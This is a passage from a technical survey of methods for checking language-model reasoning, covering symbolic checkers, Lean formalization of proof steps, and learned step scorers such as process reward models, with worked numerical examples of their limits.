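Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, did this with a test called PrOntoQA. A program invents a small hierarchy of categories and picks a path through it as the proof. It then turns each logical statement into a plain English sentence. One problem states that cats are carnivores, that carnivores are mammals and that carnivores are not herbivorous. It then asks whether Fae, who is a cat, is not herbivorous. The proof needs only one rule, modus ponens:

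from ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) and f(a), conclude g(a)

In words, if everything that is f is also g, and a is f, then a is g.

The grammar is simple enough that the program can also use it in reverse, to convert each sentence a model writes into a logical formula. The program then checks whether that formula follows from the earlier ones.

| Step in Fae's problem | How the program classifies it |
|---|---|
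| "Fae is a carnivore." | Valid and part of the expected proof |
| "Fae is not herbivorous," straight after "Fae is a cat" | Valid, but skips a step |
| "Every cat is a mammal." | Valid only with an extra rule that joins two general statements |
| "Fae is a mammal," after "Fae is a carnivore" | Valid but "misleading", because it doesn't help answer the question |
| "Every carnivore is a cat." | Invalid |

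Many of the problems use made-up categories such as "wumpus", so that models can't rely on what they know about animals.

Saparov and He tested GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, and only the largest version of InstructGPT did better than chance. On five-inference problems about made-up categories, 93.2% of that model's steps were valid by modus ponens alone and 5.9% were invalid. Yet its accuracy fell to chance when the problem listed the facts in the reverse of the proof's order. When a proof failed, the first departure from the expected proof was usually a valid but misleading step. The longer the model went without returning to the expected proof, the less likely it was to return.

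These models are long out of date, but the result still shows that the share of valid steps is a poor measure of problem-solving, because a model can reason validly at nearly every step and never reach the answer.

Saparov and He also compared answer accuracy with several ways of scoring the proofs. The most permissive score, which allows skipped steps and the extra rule, matched answer accuracy best. They conclude that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning and that the permissive score is the best proof score. This is somewhat circular, because each measure is used as evidence for the other. The permissive score also requires only an unbroken path from the premises to the conclusion, so a "correct" proof can contain an invalid step elsewhere.

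The parser marks any sentence outside its grammar as incorrect, even if the logic is sound. Each prompt therefore included eight worked examples to show the model what kind of sentences to write.

### Moves that a simulator can label

Planning problems allow a similar check on actions. Pisano and Navigli used problems in PDDL, a formal language that specifies what each action requires and what it changes. A simulator determines whether an action is possible and what situation it leads to. A planner then looks for a shortest solution from that situation. Together, the two programs assign every action to one of five categories. The examples below are from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them.

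| Category | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Not executable | Walking into a wall | 0 |
| Dead end | Pushing a box into a corner that isn't a target | 0.25 |
| Backtracking | Entering an alcove that the worker has to leave the same way | 0.5 |
| Suboptimal | Taking a longer route to the next box | 0.75 |
| Optimal | Taking a shortest route | 1 |

Only the first category is about validity. The other four grade legal moves by their utility, so one of these moves can still score 0.25. These labels are more exact than estimates made by having a model finish a chain many times, because the planner calculates whether the goal is still reachable.

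The dataset has 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems, and none needed human annotation. The program, not a language model, chose the actions and put them into words with templates, so these are supplied chains that don't read much like a model's reasoning. The same simulator could label a plan that a model wrote, as long as the model named its actions in a form the program recognized.

Step scorers trained on mathematics did badly on these chains. Pisano and Navigli describe Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the strongest scorer of its size, but its F1 for finding the first faulty step was 44.0% on the main test set and 17.3% on a puzzle type called Rooms. In Rooms it accepted every sound chain but found the error in only 9.5% of the flawed ones. The unfamiliar wording may partly explain this, since the scores rose above 90% after further training on the planning data.

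### Values that an interpreter can check

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied an exact check to steps that models wrote themselves. The tested model has to predict what a short Python program will output without running it. Another model first inserts print statements after important assignments, after loops and just before the result. The tested model reasons in words about each part, then states the value the next print statement would show. A Python interpreter supplies the true values for the check.

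| Model | Final outputs correct | Intermediate values correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 75.2% | 51.2% |
| CODEI/O-7B | 62.5% | 56.8% |
| CodeReasoner-7B | 85.6% | 63.5% |
| Wang and colleagues' model, rewarded for final outputs only | 84.5% | 66.3% |
| StepCodeReasoner, also rewarded for intermediate values | 91.6% | 80.7% |

The two columns count different things, because a program has about three intermediate values but only one output. Together they still give a lower limit on how often intermediate values are wrong when the output is right. CodeReasoner-7B got 36.5% of the values and 14.4% of the outputs wrong. If every program has the same number of values, programs with wrong outputs account for at most 14.4 of the 36.5 points, even if all their values were wrong. The other 22.1 points must come from programs whose output the model predicted correctly, so at least 22.1 /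 85.6 = 26% of the values in those programs were wrong.

Some of these errors could be formatting mistakes by models that had never practiced the task. But the model in the fourth row had learned the format from worked examples and still got only 66.3% of the values right.

The same calculation on Wang and colleagues' numbers shows that at least 12% of StepCodeReasoner's intermediate values were wrong in programs whose output it predicted correctly. The result doesn't support their claim that rewarding each step effectively eliminates right answers reached by flawed reasoning.

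The interpreter also checks only part of the chain. It ignores the model's explanations, so a model can describe a change wrongly and still get credit for the right value. It doesn't check values inside loops, where a lot of the computation happens, because the loops contain no print statements.

### Translating prose into Lean

Checking mathematical prose requires a much more expressive language. Lean is a proof assistant in which people and models can state and prove theorems from most areas of mathematics. They usually write proofs as short commands, called tactics, which Lean expands into elementary inferences. A small program called the kernel then checks those inferences against fixed rules, so a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning, so a careful checker has to look for that as well.

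To check one step of a prose chain, a model writes a small theorem with the earlier facts as premises and the new claim as the conclusion. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, give the example of a shirt that costs $14.40 after a 60% discount. For the step "So, the original price of the shirt was $36", the theorem is in effect:

if s = 14.40 and s = 0.4 × p, then p = 36

A second model then writes a proof, and Lean checks it. The step doesn't contain the number 0.4, so the translating model had to take it from the problem or from an earlier step. If the chain had the discount wrong, the verdict would depend on which source the model used.

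As Gasarch warned, Lean can't detect that a theorem means something different from the original sentence. In *Safe*, GPT-4o-mini rated 18.6% of the translated steps as poor matches for the prose. *MathAdv* (2026) translated problem statements into Lean and, after Lean had accepted the syntax, had both a second model and a human expert compare the meanings. The check therefore still depends on reading the prose correctly, although comparing two statements is usually much easier than judging a proof.

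A translator can also correct a mistake in the reasoning it translates, which hides the mistake from the checker. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) tests for this by making small changes to correct problems and proofs. For example, in a proof that goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, the 14 is changed to 16. A faithful translation keeps the mistake, and Lean rejects it. If the translator puts the 14 back, Lean accepts the proof even though the prose is wrong.

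Most models restored the original numbers and symbols. The five of the seven that weren't built for translating proofs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept an average of just 6.3% of the changed ones, excluding outputs that matched neither version. The two specialized systems, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, kept 41.8% and 26.1%. In one altered proof, the instruction was to rewrite 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2². The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages repairs because a faithful translation of a false step normally won't compile. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions might help.

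Gui and colleagues also deleted the justification for a step and kept its conclusion. On competition problems, the models supplied the missing reasoning in 57% to 86% of the cases that could be classified. This is less clearly a mistake, because the study counts it as a repair even when a single short command fills the gap. But a checker that fills gaps automatically is no use for finding solutions with missing steps, which the judges in VAIR also had trouble catching.

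### When a step has no proof

*Safe* shows how much of an ordinary chain this method can cover. Liu and colleagues had a Llama 3.1 model solve 500 problems from MATH, and GPT-4o translated the steps. A specialized model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then made up to 16 attempts to prove each translated step.

| Stage | Steps | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 43,652 | 100% |
| Translated into a theorem that Lean could read | 30,809 | 70.6% |
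| Proved | 25,017 | 57.3% |

The paper reports that 72.2% of steps were translated, but its counts give 70.6%. Some of the remaining steps needed no check because they only repeated or summarized something. Others failed in translation or involved topics such as geometry that are hard to express in Lean.

Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the 5,733 poorly matched theorems were proved. The share of all steps that ended with a proof of roughly the right claim therefore lies between 44%, if all of those theorems were proved, and 57%, if none were.

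A missing proof is weak evidence against a step. The translation may have turned a correct step into a false theorem, or the prover may have run out of attempts. Of the steps with proofs, 56.7% came from chains that reached the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps where the prover failed. The system also never tries to prove that a step is false, though such a proof would be much stronger evidence of an error.

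Because of this noise, Liu and colleagues don't reject a chain when a proof fails. They trained a small neural network to predict from the sequence of outcomes whether the final answer is right, and used it to pick the best of five Llama-3.1-8B solutions to each of 500 test problems from MATH.

| Method | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 49.1% |
| Best of five by the Lean outcomes | 55.1% |
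| Best of five by a trained step scorer | 58.1% |
| Best of five by both | 60.0% |

The Lean checks added 1.9 points to what the step scorer achieved alone, but required four to eight times as many model calls. The program no longer makes the final judgment on the chain, because its verdicts are only the input to an outcome verifier trained on final answers. Better provers would leave fewer true theorems unproved, but they wouldn't correct the mistranslations.

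### Theorems with machine-checked proofs

In research mathematics, the aim is usually to establish a theorem, and the formal proof doesn't have to follow the prose. Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside the ordinary one when it settled a long-standing question about fluid dynamics in September 2026. Cook adds that producing such proofs was extremely tedious until very recently.

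OpenAI's November 2026 result on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, shows what a formal proof settles. The standard algorithm takes about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI proved that, in the usual theoretical model, the minimum number of operations lies between

c × N × (log N)^(1/2) and C × N × (log N)^(1/2 + ε)

where c is a constant, ε can be any positive number, and C may depend on ε. According to Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, the Lean version includes a short, readable statement of the theorem. It defines an operation as a weighted sum of two earlier values, and the cost of a transform as the fewest operations that compute it exactly. A blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the whole proof in about four hours. Ikesan found no unfinished parts and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. As a test, Ikesan also changed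 the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the check correctly failed.

To accept the theorem, a reader therefore has to understand a few definitions and trust Lean, but doesn't have to follow the 41-page preprint. For the same reason, the formal proof doesn't show whether the preprint's reasoning is sound. The preprint could omit an essential step, or contain a wrong one that the formal version avoids, and the theorem would still be true. The Lean proof also doesn't cover the preprint's corollary about multiplying polynomials, so a reader has to judge that part from the preprint's argument alone.

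The limits of the formal statement matter in other cases too. OpenAI's companion paper on matrix multiplication includes a lower bound for a certain kind of network. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed the Lean proof with two checking programs. But OpenAI hadn't formalized the connection to general Boolean circuits, so the auditors had to prove it themselves. Many other results have no formal proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

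For an earlier set of ten results, OpenAI released a Lean proof of each and, separately, a model's narration of its thinking, according to a statement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Readers can trust a formally checked proof and still find the model's account of its reasoning hard to follow. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses OpenAI's proof of a theorem that Yuen had left open in 2016 after proving a weaker version. Yuen presumed the proof was correct, partly because of the reported Lean formalization, but found the accompanying reasoning document "interesting but opaque" and expected to need some time to digest the argument.

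## How learned classifiers score generated reasoning

Most reasoning chains are ordinary prose, which a program can't check without a translation into a formal language. A trained scorer accepts any text and returns numbers, so it can score a chain as soon as a model has written it. The meaning of these numbers depends on the text the scorer receives, the labels it was trained on and the mistakes its training penalized.

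### Similarity, entailment and information gain

Early scorers of reasoning chains reused models that other researchers had built for simpler tasks. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, defined 18 scores of this kind. Many of them compare sentences using vectors that represent their meanings. For each step h_i in a chain, ROSCOE looks for the most similar sentence s_j in the problem:

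alignment(h_i) = (1 + max_j cos(h_i, s_j)) / 2

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, so the alignment runs from 0 to 1. ROSCOE calls the average over all steps "faithfulness", but it is a rough measure of groundedness and doesn't measure whether the chain reflects the model's computation. "His second stop came after 15 miles" contradicts the bike-trip problem but uses nearly the same words, so it would probably still get a high alignment.

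Other ROSCOE scores use an entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. ROSCOE finds the two steps most likely to contradict each other and subtracts the probability of that contradiction from 1, so a single clear contradiction gives a low score. But comparing sentences in pairs misses errors that depend on several facts at once. For example, "The stops are 35 miles apart" is wrong in the bike-trip problem but doesn't contradict any single sentence in it.

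None of this requires labels for valid and invalid steps, but some ROSCOE scores require someone to write a reference solution to compare with the chain.

*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) splits each step into premises and a conclusion, then uses an entailment classifier to estimate the probability that the premises imply the conclusion. An unsupported conclusion gets a low score even if it contradicts nothing. A separate score measures whether the conclusion contradicts the problem or earlier conclusions.

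Their third measure, information gain, is about utility. It is the amount by which a step raises the log probability of the answer:

gain(s_i) = log P(a | s_1, …, s_i) − log P(a | s_1, …, s_(i−1))

Trained versions of Google's T5 language model estimate the two probabilities. If a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.6, its gain is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A step that only repeats an earlier one barely changes the probability, so its gain is close to zero.

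In this formula, a is the answer the chain reaches, whether or not it is right, so a high gain means only that a step leads toward that answer. In the chain with the arithmetic slip, the faulty step "60 − 15 = 55" probably has a positive gain because it makes the wrong answer, 35, easier to predict.

Prasad and colleagues score a whole chain by its lowest step score on each measure, because they consider a chain only as good as its worst step.

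### A classifier trained on 100 rationales

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Small Language Models Help Large Language Models Reason Better?*, trained a scorer on human ratings instead. In their system, a small model writes a rationale, a short chain of reasoning about supplied paragraphs, and a much larger model uses it to answer a question. They wanted to train the small model by rewarding good rationales, which takes far more ratings than people can supply, so they needed an automatic scorer.

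Three researchers rated 100 rationales, and the team trained two logistic regression classifiers on the results. This is one of the simplest kinds of classifier:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The input x is a TF-IDF vector, which has one number for each word. The number is high if the word is frequent in this rationale but rare in others. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. One classifier estimates the probability that a rationale is logical, consistent and coherent, and the other estimates the probability that it is fluent, natural and readable. A rationale that failed on any of a classifier's three qualities counted as a negative example for that classifier.

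Word counts contain little information about logic. In its usual form, TF-IDF ignores word order, so "Corbucci died before Reisz" and "Reisz died before Corbucci" have the same vector. The first classifier labeled 8 of the 10 test rationales correctly, and the second labeled 9 correctly. If those ten had the same mix of labels as the full set, always choosing the more common label would have been correct for about 6 and 8 of them, respectively. Still, on the same ten rationales, the classifiers agreed with the human ratings better than a prompted 11-billion-parameter model did, and they were much faster.

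### Learning from final answers

Outcome verifiers learn from whether answers are correct, so they don't need human ratings. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built one and introduced GSM8K. They trained a generator on about 7,500 problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. They labelled each solution 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, which gave them roughly 750,000 labelled solutions to train the verifier on.

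The verifier is a language model with a small addition that outputs a number after every token (a word or word fragment). Training pushes all of these numbers toward the solution's label y:

loss = Σ_t (v_t − y)²

Here v_t is the verifier's output after token t, and the output after the last token is the score for the whole solution. The verifier also continues to train on ordinary text prediction, which improved its judgments.

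The score partway through a chain estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Squared error is lowest when each prediction equals the average label of all solutions that begin the same way, which is the share of them that end in the right answer. The score therefore measures utility in the second of the two senses that Lee and Hockenmaier found, and an invalid step that rarely affects the answer would hardly lower it.

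Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are wrong for flawed solutions that reach the right answer. But the verifier doesn't always reproduce this mistake. In one of their hand-picked examples, it gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer. The verifier may have learned to mark down similar reasoning because it usually led to wrong answers in the training data.

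### Human labels for each step

An outcome label doesn't indicate where a solution went wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, therefore paid people to label individual steps. The resulting collection, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. The labelers followed these definitions:

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
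| Neutral | The step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and its computations are all easy to verify |
| Positive | The step meets the conditions for neutral and also makes progress toward the solution |
| Negative | Any other step |

These labels combine validity with other qualities. The bike-trip step "60 ÷ 20 = 3, so the first stop came a third of the way in" is valid but doesn't help, so it would be neutral. Read literally, the definitions also make a correct step negative if its calculation is hard to verify. Elsewhere in the paper, Lightman and colleagues describe neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, which they could later count as positive or negative.

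The labelers knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to bias them toward one method. For nearly all the data, the labelers stopped at the first step they marked negative. This saved work and made the comparison with outcome labels fairer, because the step labels added only the location of the first mistake.

Lightman and colleagues collected most of PRM800K in ten rounds and retrained their PRM between rounds. They mostly chose solutions that ended in a wrong answer but got high scores from the latest PRM. Labelling these was especially informative because the PRM must have missed a mistake in each one. Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, so few of the labelled mistakes can come from solutions like those in VAIR, where the reasoning is flawed but the answer is right.

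To train a PRM on such labels, developers have it predict each step's label from the problem and the solution up to that point. *OpenR* (2024) describes a common arrangement, in which a special marker follows each step and the model learns to predict a plus or minus sign there. The usual objective is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ_t [y_t log p_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − p_t)]

Here n is the number of labelled steps, y_t is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and p_t is the predicted probability that the step is good. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum if the step is good and 2.30 if it is bad, so the sum penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Once trained, the PRM can score all the steps in a chain in a single pass over the text.

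Researchers also have to decide how to treat the steps after the first error. PRM800K generally leaves them unlabelled, while *AutoPRM* (2024) labels them all incorrect. A scorer trained this second way learns to judge whether the chain contains an error so far, rather than whether the latest step follows from the ones before it.

Programs can replace human labelers when the steps are in a form that a program can check. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses chains made of explicit facts and rules, so the validity of each step is known. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels each step by whether Lean accepts a translation of it, so translation errors can produce wrong labels. For example, one solution correctly relies on the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but the Lean translation referred to the relevant theorem in a form that the installed library didn't accept,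 so the sound step got an error label.

### Labels from repeated attempts

Most training chains aren't in a form that a program can check, and human labels are expensive. Math-Shepherd, a method and dataset from 2024, instead labels a step by how often a language model reaches the right answer from there. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, give the formula for the label of step i:

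r_i = (continuations from step i that reach the correct answer) / (all continuations from step i)

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, based on random samples. It measures a step's utility, so it can be badly wrong about validity. Suppose a chain for the bike trip contains the invalid step "The second stop is at mile 60 − 15 = 55." A model continues the chain eight times. In six of the continuations, it corrects the error or recalculates the position, and ends with 25 miles.

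| Way of labelling the step | Label |
|---|---|
| The share of continuations that succeed | 0.75 |
| 1 if at least half succeed, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| 1 if any succeed, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| 1 if the step is valid, otherwise 0 | 0 |

All three Monte Carlo rules train the scorer to rate this step as good. Using a better model to write the continuations could make the problem worse, because it may recover from more mistakes.

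Valid steps can get bad labels too. On a hard problem, a model might have a 10% chance of finishing correctly from a valid step. All eight continuations would then fail 0.9^8 ≈ 43% of the time, and the step would get a label of 0 under every Monte Carlo rule.

Measuring how much the step changed the chance of success helps somewhat. Lee, Hong and Lee describe process advantage verifiers. The training labels for these verifiers add this change, measured with a second model, to the ordinary Monte Carlo estimate. If all eight continuations from just before the slip had succeeded, the change would be −0.25, which suggests a problem that is not apparent from the 0.75 alone. An invalid step that never affects the answer would still go undetected.

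*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) also labels steps by relative progress, in chains of reasoning about software tests. It uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 for the first step and for any step that follows a score of zero. To build a test set, the researchers reviewed 450 step labels by hand and changed 46.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that researchers use the term PRM for both kinds of scorer. A score of 0.75 can therefore mean that a step is 75% likely to be valid, or that a chain has a 75% chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Users need to know which labels a PRM's developers used, because the output looks the same either way.

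### From step scores to a chain score

Developers need a single score for each chain to choose among several chains or decide whether to accept one. They commonly use the minimum, product or mean of the step scores. The table applies these rules to two chains with four steps each.

| Rule | Chain A: 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.90 | Chain B: 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 |
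| Product | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.5, chain A fails under the minimum and the product but passes under the mean. The rule can also change which chain scores higher. Chain B scores higher under the minimum because it has no especially weak step, while chain A scores higher under the product and the mean.

The minimum step score best fits the definition of a valid chain, because one invalid step makes a chain invalid. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* uses the minimum, and Sun and colleagues in effect used it too when they rejected any VAIR solution with a step scored below 0.5.

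Lightman and colleagues use the product of the step scores and interpret it as the probability that every step is correct. In their tests, taking the product and counting neutral steps as positive worked best. However, the product penalizes long chains. Twenty-five steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.47, so the chain would fail at a threshold of 0.5 even though no single step looks suspicious. That is reasonable if each step has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, but not if the classifier scores every step slightly too low.

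The mean has the opposite weakness, because a fatal mistake in a long chain barely affects it. If 19 steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the mean is 0.91.

The choice should also depend on what the step scores mean. Multiplying makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is valid, given that the earlier steps are. A score based on Monte Carlo labels already estimates the chance that the whole chain succeeds, given everything written so far, so multiplying several of them would count the same uncertainty more than once. The score after the last step would be a more natural choice, and chain A would then pass easily with 0.90.

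### Verifiers that write an analysis

A conventional PRM scores a chain without first writing an analysis. *SOCREVAL* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) found that writing one could help. It prompted GPT-4, rather than training a scorer, to answer the question itself, analyze the supplied chain and then grade it from 1 to 5. The grades had a correlation of 0.58 with human grades, compared with 0.40 for a prompt that asked only for the grade. But answering the question first may expose the grader to the answer confirmation bias that Sun and colleagues propose.

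Generative verifiers are trained to write an analysis of the reasoning they judge. GenRM (2024) judges whole solutions. Its score is the probability of the word "Yes", and one version writes an analysis first. ThinkPRM and GenPRM (both 2025) analyze individual steps. *AdvancedMathBench* trains a judge that also explains its verdicts.

Writing lets a verifier do calculations that it can't do reliably in one pass. To check a step that multiplies two long numbers, a conventional PRM has to reach its verdict without any written working. A generative verifier can do the multiplication in stages and compare the result. Its analysis also tells a human reader what it objected to. Developers can have it write several analyses of the same chain and average the results:

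score = (1/K) × Σ_k P("Yes" | analysis k)

Generative verifiers take more compute than conventional PRMs because they write out their analysis. A conventional PRM scores a ten-step chain in one pass, while a generative verifier that writes 200 tokens about each step has to produce 2,000 tokens one after another. Averaging over eight analyses raises the total to 16,000. With best-of-64 selection, analyzing every solution to one problem just once would take 128,000 tokens.

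The analysis is itself a generated chain, so it can contain invalid steps or end in a verdict that doesn't follow from it. If developers reward only the verdict, just as answer-based rewards score only a solver's final answer, they can reward a bad analysis that reaches a correct verdict, and checking the analysis requires another judge.

### Getting labels without annotators

Several designs from 2026 reduce the need for labels. Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without step labels or final answers, using a language model's own probabilities. They write a plus sign after every step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the faulty step, and measure how likely the model considers those signs. The score for a first error at step j is

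S(j) = log p⁻_j + Σ_(t<j) log p⁺_t

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the model's probabilities for a plus and a minus, rescaled to add up to 1. If there is no error, the score is the sum of log p⁺ over all steps.

Suppose the model gives the three steps of a chain probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 for a plus sign. Converting the scores back into probabilities gives:

| Position of the first error | Calculation | Probability |
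|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Step 2 | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Step 3 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| No error | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.22 |

Gadetsky and colleagues evaluate several chains in one text, so that the earlier chains serve as examples for the later ones. At first, the model gave implausibly high scores when every chain had its error at the same position, so they corrected for this. They then used reinforcement learning to train a PRM to choose positions with high scores. The trained PRM scores each chain on its own.

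The training signal comes from the model's own judgments, so the method would not reveal a kind of mistake that the model consistently misses. The chains came from PRM800K, and Lightman and colleagues had selected most of those using correct answers and a PRM trained on human labels, so the data still contains some indirect supervision.

Lee, Hong and Lee keep the correct answer but avoid the repeated continuations. Their label, contrastive pointwise mutual information, measures how much a step raises the probability of the correct answer A compared with M wrong ones:

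r_i = log [P(A | q, s_i) / P(A | q)] − (1/M) × Σ_m log [P(W_m | q, s_i) / P(W_m | q)]

Here q is the problem, s_i is the step and W_m is a wrong answer. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one, the label is ln 2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.39. If the step doubles all the probabilities, the label is 0, because the right answer is no more likely relative to the wrong ones. The first term resembles RECEVAL's information gain, but it uses the right answer instead of the answer the chain reaches.

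The model only has to read the candidate answers to compute these probabilities. Producing the labels took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens than producing Monte Carlo labels with eight continuations. The labels are noisy for early steps, so a variant uses a Monte Carlo label for the first step.

These labels also measure utility. The statement "So the distance is 25 miles" greatly raises the probability of 25, whether or not the earlier steps justify it. In the chain with a gap, this unsupported step would therefore probably receive a favorable label when it should fail.

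Before training, Lee, Hong and Lee convert the labels to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting the median, dividing by a measure of spread and applying an S-shaped function. The median becomes 0.5, so about half the steps get labels below 0.5 even if nearly all of them are valid. A label below 0.5 therefore means only that the step contributed less than the median step.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, starts from reward models, which usually learn only from comparisons of complete responses. Their outputs partway through a response were often close to useless for predicting which of two responses would turn out better. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the training loss:

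lookahead = Σ_k (r_k − r_K)²
smoothness = Σ_k (r_(k−1) − r_k)²

The output after token k is r_k, and r_K is the final score. In each pair of outputs, training adjusts only the earlier one, so the final score isn't pulled toward earlier outputs. The first penalty is lowest when each output equals the expected final score. This gives developers scores for individual steps without step labels, but the scores again predict the outcome and don't directly measure validity.

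### How far to trust a score

Monte Carlo labels also contain sampling error. If the true chance of success from a step is 75%, eight continuations will produce exactly six successes only 31% of the time. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that ordinary cross-entropy training uses the observed share as if it were the true probability. It would treat 6 successes out of 8 the same as 600 out of 800.

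Their scorer, BetaPRM, outputs two numbers for each step. The mean μ is the estimated chance of success, and the concentration κ represents how confident the scorer is in that estimate. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its standard deviation is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

Training maximizes the probability of the observed number of successes. The next table shows why this discourages unjustified confidence. It compares two predictions that both have a mean of 0.75, one almost certain (κ is very large) and the other less so (κ = 4).

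| Observed result | Probability under the confident prediction | Probability under the less confident prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 succeed | 31% | 17% |
| 2 of 8 succeed | 0.4% | 3.6% |

Confidence helps when the prediction is right and hurts when it is badly wrong. An additional penalty discourages high confidence when μ differs from the observed share.

When choosing among solutions, a developer can subtract a multiple of σ from each step's score. Subtracting one σ gives a step with a mean of 0.75 a score of 0.56 if κ is 4 and 0.71 if κ is 99. Li and colleagues also use the uncertainty to decide when to stop generating solutions and which unfinished ones to continue in a different way. However, the uncertainty is about the model's chance of success, not the step's validity. If a model nearly always recovers from a certain invalid step, BetaPRM should learn to give that step a high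 score with high confidence.

A scorer can also be reliable for one model and too optimistic about another. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two sources of error:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Let r be the predicted score for a reasoning step, q₁ the chance of success from that step for the model that wrote the training continuations, and q₂ the chance for the model that someone now wants to use. If q₁ is 0.75 and q₂ is 0.40, even a perfectly trained scorer would predict r = 0.75 and overestimate the second model's chance by 0.35.

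Their BayesianPRM combines several scorers in a weighted average. An additional network estimates which scorers are most reliable for the chain in question, having learned from steps with known success counts. The system then shifts weight toward the scorers with lower predictions. The weight of scorer m is proportional to

reliability_m × exp(−r_m / β)

where β sets the strength of the shift. If three equally reliable scorers predict 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, their plain average is 0.70. With β = 0.5, the weighted average is 0.65.

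This correction doesn't depend on how weak the new model is. A weighted average also can't be lower than its lowest input, so if all three scorers predict 0.9, the result is 0.9 no matter how badly the weaker model would perform.

### Using the rest of the chain

A conventional PRM scores each step using only the problem and the chain so far, even though the later steps are also available once the chain is complete. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a generative verifier that also receives the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, ThinkPRM and GenPRM analyze each step without using their previous verdicts.

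For each step, GPRM writes an analysis of whether the step is consistent with earlier steps, whether later steps use it reasonably, whether it is correct in itself and whether it helps solve the original problem. It then labels the step correct or incorrect. Zhang and colleagues first trained GPRM to imitate a stronger model's analyses of solutions with inserted errors, then used reinforcement learning on difficult cases from PRM800K.

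The later steps help in scoring chains where a model tries an idea, notices a problem and changes course. A conventional PRM may mark the abandoned idea as the first error, although the final argument doesn't depend on it. But using later steps also changes what the score means, because two of the four checks are about whether a step is useful. A valid step that leads nowhere could count as incorrect, and an early error could pass because the model later fixed it. Using earlier verdicts is also risky, since one mistaken verdict can influence all the later ones.

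GPRM also requires more computation when guiding a model as it writes. Before GPRM can compare three possible next steps, the model must complete a chain from each, because GPRM needs to examine the steps that follow.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* deals with corrected mistakes in a different way. Its scorer estimates two probabilities for each step: α_t, the probability that the step breaks a valid chain, and β_t, the probability that it repairs an invalid one. If g_t is the probability that the chain is free of unresolved errors after step t, then

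g_t = g_(t−1) × (1 − α_t) + (1 − g_(t−1)) × β_t

with g_0 = 1. The table follows a chain in which the second step is probably a mistake and the third probably corrects it.

| Step | α | β | Calculation | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.39 × 0.95 + 0.61 × 0.80 | 0.86 |

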